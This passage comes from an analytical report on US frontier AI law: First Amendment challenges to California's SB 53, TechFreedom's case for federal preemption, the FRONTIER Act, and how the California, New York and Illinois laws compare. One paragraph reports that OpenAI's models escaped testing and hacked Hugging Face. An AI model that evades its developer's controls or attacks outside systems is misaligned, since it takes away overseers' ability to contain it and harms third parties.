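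*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is closer to SB 53 because it concerned compelled speech about a company's own policies. California required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they moderated such content. The Ninth Circuit held that these reports were not commercial speech, so *Zauderer* did not apply. It instead used strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and found that the reporting requirement probably failed that test. The judges suggested that California could have asked companies whether they moderated a category without making them define it.

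An opponent of SB 53 could rely heavily on that last point. A large developer's framework must describe how it defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer therefore has to write a definition around a term the state chose, on a subject where experts disagree. The framework is also not an advertisement. If Barthold is right that the First Amendment protects what AI systems produce, a developer could add that California is making it explain its editorial choices, much as the state made X explain its own. The coalition's earlier claim that the harms are "entirely theoretical" would also support a legal challenge, because of what the Supreme Court said in *NIFLA* about hypothetical harm.

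California has a strong answer. The framework describes what a company does with its own product, and the state doesn't dictate the contents. According to the committee, the bill only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, so a company that thinks the danger is exaggerated could presumably say so. Explaining how it tests whether its model could help someone make biological weapons is also more technical than defining hate speech, and doesn't reveal the company's view of its users' politics. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, which reduces the burden. Anthropic, which supported the bill, told the committee that it and several competitors already published such documents.

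The requirement to publish a framework would probably survive if a court treated it as a factual disclosure about a product, but would be in real danger of being struck down under strict scrutiny. A court seems somewhat more likely to treat it as a factual disclosure, because the disputed categories in *X Corp.* were political and the ones in SB 53 mostly are not. Lawmakers also removed a riskier provision from the July version, which would have made a developer publish its reasons for releasing a model that posed a catastrophic risk. That is much closer to demanding an opinion than the final bill's requirement to summarize the assessments, their results and the steps taken.

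It is uncertain whether TechFreedom would make this argument. It cares about the speech rights of AI companies, and in 2024 it filed comments with the Federal Communications Commission on a proposal to require broadcasters to disclose AI-generated content in political advertising. TechFreedom's summary of its Action Plan comments lists those filings but doesn't describe their arguments. The searches found no statement of its view on mandatory safety disclosures in any field.

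### Court challenges so far

The lawsuit over state AI law that Jung described for WLF in June 2026 was against Colorado, and Jung doesn't mention one against SB 53. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block the Colorado AI Act, the Department of Justice joined two weeks later, and the court blocked enforcement three days after that. The state's attorney general had already agreed to pause enforcement, so the episode is weak evidence of how a court would rule on a law that a state chose to defend.

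In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) discussed the choices California faced in implementing SB 53, which suggests that no court had struck it down. A case could still be pending, and only a search of court dockets could rule that out. A ruling on the framework would matter beyond California because New York and Illinois have also enacted laws built around safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

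OpenAI, a likely challenger to SB 53, had opposed the law but asked for a tougher version in August 2026, after its own models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The incident would also help California in court, because SB 53 lists a model evading its developer's control as one route to catastrophe. This case did not cause harm on that scale, but the state could now point to a real example.

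## Why does TechFreedom want Congress, not the states, to set the rules?

A legislature can answer most of the objections to SB 1047 by rewriting the bill, but not the objection that states shouldn't regulate AI development at all. TechFreedom has made a version of that objection in two filings to the federal government, and Szóka is a named author of one.

### Jung's case against state AI rules

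In early 2025, a House of Representatives privacy working group considering a national privacy law asked how that law should treat state AI frameworks, including rules on automated decisions about people. Jung (2025), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, answered that the federal law should override those frameworks, which lawyers call preemption. Companies offer AI services nationwide, he wrote, so one state's rules end up binding all of them.

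Jung argued that states lack the capacity to regulate a technology as fast-moving as AI, that their laws conflict, and that they disagree about how risky it is and how to oversee it. He credited these premises to a June 2024 Lawfare article by Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*. Because that article was about AI safety laws, the reasoning applies to frontier-model laws at least as naturally as to privacy laws. But accepting it doesn't require disliking SB 53, since Ball later praised that bill.

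Jung's evidence has less to do with frontier models. He pointed to eighteen California AI laws that took effect in January 2025, on subjects such as deepfake pornography and tools for detecting AI-generated content, and to a state privacy agency's proposed rules on automated decisions. A company subject to all of these could face enforcement by the attorney general and several agencies, as well as private lawsuits. Jung fairly describes overlapping enforcement, but his examples did not include SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

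The capacity argument fits the two laws best. Bullock (2026), who opposes broad preemption, supported it in *Congress Should Do Something*, arguing that the federal government has far more expertise and regulatory experience than any state. His example was xAI, which complied with SB 53 by publishing a bare, general framework. California has no realistic way to demand a better one. Phillips-Robins and Singer also noted that neither state's law explains how officials should analyse the reports they receive. These are good reasons to want a federal regime, but weaker reasons to remove the state laws before one exists, because the public learns something from even a bare framework.

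The claim that states disagree about risk is harder to apply. New York copied California's definition of catastrophic risk, and the frontier AI law Illinois passed in July 2026 follows it closely. The other 47 states had no comparable law at that point, which could reflect disagreement or a lack of time.

Jung also wanted any federal privacy law to cover AI companies' use of data only where it causes concrete harm to privacy. Such a law would not address biological weapons or loss of control of a model. If its preemption clause were broad enough to override SB 53, nothing equivalent would replace the state law.

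### The filing Szóka co-wrote

Dunstan, Szóka and Jung (2025) sent the second filing, *Comments of TechFreedom*, to the White House science office on 27 October 2025, four weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. They agreed that preemption of "intrusive and potentially destructive state AI laws is necessary" and urged Congress to act as quickly as possible.

This is the closest thing found to a statement by Szóka on the two laws, but the connection is loose. The section on preemption names neither law, and he may not consider a disclosure law intrusive. A footnote cites two articles about a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, including one that defends it as a "strategic pause", which suggests that he had some sympathy for the idea. Searches found nothing else by him on the moratorium or on the executive order that followed in December 2025.

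Most of the section argues against using the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), rather than Congress, to override state AI rules. The administration's AI Action Plan had asked the FCC to examine whether such rules interfered with its work, and the three authors replied that the agency has no power to override them unless they directly affect communications networks. A federal agency can preempt state law only within the authority Congress gave it, and the FCC's authority covers communication by wire and radio. An AI system can run entirely inside a data centre. They wrote that even when an AI system sends data over a network, the FCC has no more claim to regulate it than the Department of Transportation has to regulate farming because produce travels on highways.

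TechFreedom also argued against two ways around this limit. The first is the "ancillary" authority that the FCC sometimes claims over matters close to its core work. Courts have required the commission to show a basis in statute for such claims, and it has long declined to regulate companies such as Netflix merely because they send data over the network. The second came from Brendan Carr, the FCC's chair, who had suggested relying on a provision that stops states from prohibiting telecommunications services. TechFreedom replied that AI is not a telecommunications service, because it does not have to involve any transmission.

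This argument is evidence that TechFreedom is acting on principle, since it rules out what might have been the quickest way to remove laws the organisation dislikes. Groups on the other side agree with it. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that defends state AI laws, joined two other groups in telling the FCC that Congress had given the agency no such power.

Like TechFreedom's March 2025 comments, the filing favours existing consumer law over new rules. Its authors asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain, in a non-binding policy statement, which AI practices it considers unfair or deceptive. They acknowledged that companies had settled all of the FTC's consumer protection cases involving AI, so no court had reviewed the agency's legal theories in those cases.

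### From a moratorium to a federal standard

Congress had considered preemption before that filing. The House approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025, as part of a large budget bill, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. A five-year compromise in the Senate failed to gain support, and on 1 July senators voted 99–1 to remove the provision. The moratorium would have blocked most state AI laws without putting federal rules in their place. Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought this had confused much of the debate.

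President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025. It told the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *White House Issues Executive Order to Promote National AI Policy Framework* (2025). Szóka and his colleagues had said six weeks earlier that the FCC could not do this. A leaked draft of the order had named SB 53 as a burdensome law, but Phillips-Robins and Singer found that the published version did not mention it.

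Jung (2026) reported in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that six months after the order, only the Department of Justice had met its deadline, by creating a task force to sue states. The Commerce Department had not published its evaluation of state laws, which left the FCC waiting, and the FTC had missed its deadline by more than two months.

Jung did not think lawsuits could fill the gap, even after the administration's success against Colorado. Each lawsuit can challenge only one law, and the plaintiff has to prove that the law is unconstitutional, which may take years. A victory over SB 53 would leave the RAISE Act standing, though it might help the next plaintiff. In Colorado, the department joined a case that xAI had already brought, and Jung expected it to have more trouble with cases it starts alone.

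He therefore welcomed the administration's turn to Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had just released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would preempt, for three years, state regulation aimed specifically at AI model development, but leave in place general laws and rules on the use of AI. A House Democratic commission on AI rejected this compromise as a basis for talks, and Anthropic wanted any preemption to be read narrowly. Jung concluded that Congress was gridlocked and that "a regulatory patchwork seems inevitable".

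The draft would almost certainly have preempted SB 53 and the RAISE Act. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would probably affect those two laws and the Illinois one most. Bullock thought it would preempt well beyond them, because courts tend to look at what a law does rather than how it is labeled. A child-safety rule for chatbots might be preempted if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models. He considered the draft's federal safety provisions the best yet proposed, but thought such broad preemption made the draft harmful overall. He would have accepted simply replacing the state frontier laws with an equivalent federal regime.

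The sponsors moved towards that exchange on 23 July 2026, when they introduced a separate bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would preempt state requirements for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, which largely make up SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The preemption section has no three-year limit. It applies to "new substantive obligations", so California might argue that its older duties survive. But the section would also stop states from enforcing such laws, which suggests that the sponsors meant to include existing ones.

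In return, the largest companies would face tougher federal duties than either state imposes. Large developers would need a yearly independent audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed outside body to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development or release if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. TechFreedom had signed a letter objecting to audits and pre-deployment duties in New York, so this bill would give it the uniform rules it wants but include some requirements it opposed. Jung's article, written before the bill appeared, does not show whether he would accept that trade.

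As of September 2026, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no action on the bill beyond its referral to two House committees. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless the current Congress passes it. Democrats will then control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expected that the elections could bring a federal standard but would not end the patchwork of state laws.

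### Do SB 53 and the RAISE Act form a patchwork?

New York's amended RAISE Act is the best evidence against the patchwork argument. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies much of SB 53's text, and uses the same revenue and computing thresholds for its strictest duties. Under both laws, companies can satisfy a state requirement by meeting a federal standard that the state accepts as equivalent. Phillips-Robins and Singer concluded that, for frontier AI, the substantial extra burden that supporters of preemption predicted had not arrived.

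But the laws are not identical, and Illinois has since added a difference that matters more than any between the first two.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |
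| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| New whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Filing on ownership and business details | No | Yes | Yes |

Lawyers disagree about whether the three state laws amount to a patchwork or a national framework. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, wrote that Illinois was adding to an "emerging patchwork". Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, described the same laws as essentially a national framework. Illinois lawmakers evidently see some value in uniformity, because their act stops the state's cities and counties from regulating AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

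None of these differences forces a company to break one law to obey another. A developer can satisfy all three states by reporting every incident within 72 hours and hiring an auditor. AI Frontiers, arguing against the moratorium, knew of no clear case in which a company could not comply with two states' AI laws at once. Jung's claim that state laws conflict is therefore wrong for frontier AI if he meant it literally, though right if he meant that their requirements add up. The cost of complying with them falls mainly on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), which wants strong AI rules, granted that preemption would in principle simplify compliance.

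A better version of the argument doesn't depend on state laws conflicting. When companies comply with several laws by following the strictest, the strictest state sets the rules for everyone. Illinois has in practice given the whole country an audit requirement that New York's lawmakers had removed from their own bill. TechFreedom and its co-signatories had warned in 2025 that New York would become a national regulator. The convergence of the three laws doesn't resolve that complaint. Supporters of the Illinois act were fairly open about wanting to influence national rules. Dougherty (2026) reported that the act was meant to help create a "state-driven national standard", and that lawmakers put the three states' share of the American AI market at roughly 40%.

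The state laws could also diverge. New York's new AI office can add transparency requirements by regulation, and legislators in Michigan and Utah have introduced bills that overlap with SB 53. Bullock expects states to pass stricter laws as models become more capable, and he sees this as a reason to keep preemption narrow. Jung would presumably want Congress to act quickly because of it.

### The case for acting first

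More than 70 members of the House defended the states' role in a November 2025 letter published by the Office of Rep. Doris Matsui (2025). They opposed any revival of the moratorium while the country had no meaningful federal protections. They wrote that states could respond quickly to new harms and that SB 53 protected the public without overburdening small developers. They also said that OpenAI and Meta, which had lobbied against SB 53, spoke well of it once it was law.

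Jung had quoted Nancy Pelosi's statement against SB 1047 as evidence that Congress was taking a more measured approach than the states, but Pelosi later signed the letter defending SB 53. Trahan also signed it, eight months before she co-sponsored a bill to preempt SB 53. The letter objected to removing state laws without a replacement, and her bill supplies one, which makes her change of position less surprising.

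State laws can also serve as models for Congress. The federal draft copied some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment had argued in 2025 that state experiments with transparency rules could be valuable in the near term, and that universal preemption was probably unnecessary for now. Such experiments risk becoming permanent before anyone knows whether they work, though a later federal law could still override them.

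Waiting for Congress also does not guarantee that the executive branch will hold back in the meantime. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. This was a much heavier intervention than anything in SB 53. Bullock called it a de facto licensing regime, improvised without due process for the company.

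The main disagreement is over what should happen if Jung is right that Congress is stuck. The letter's signatories prefer state rules to no AI-specific rules, while TechFreedom's filings suggest that it would rather rely on existing consumer protection law, at least until Congress acts.
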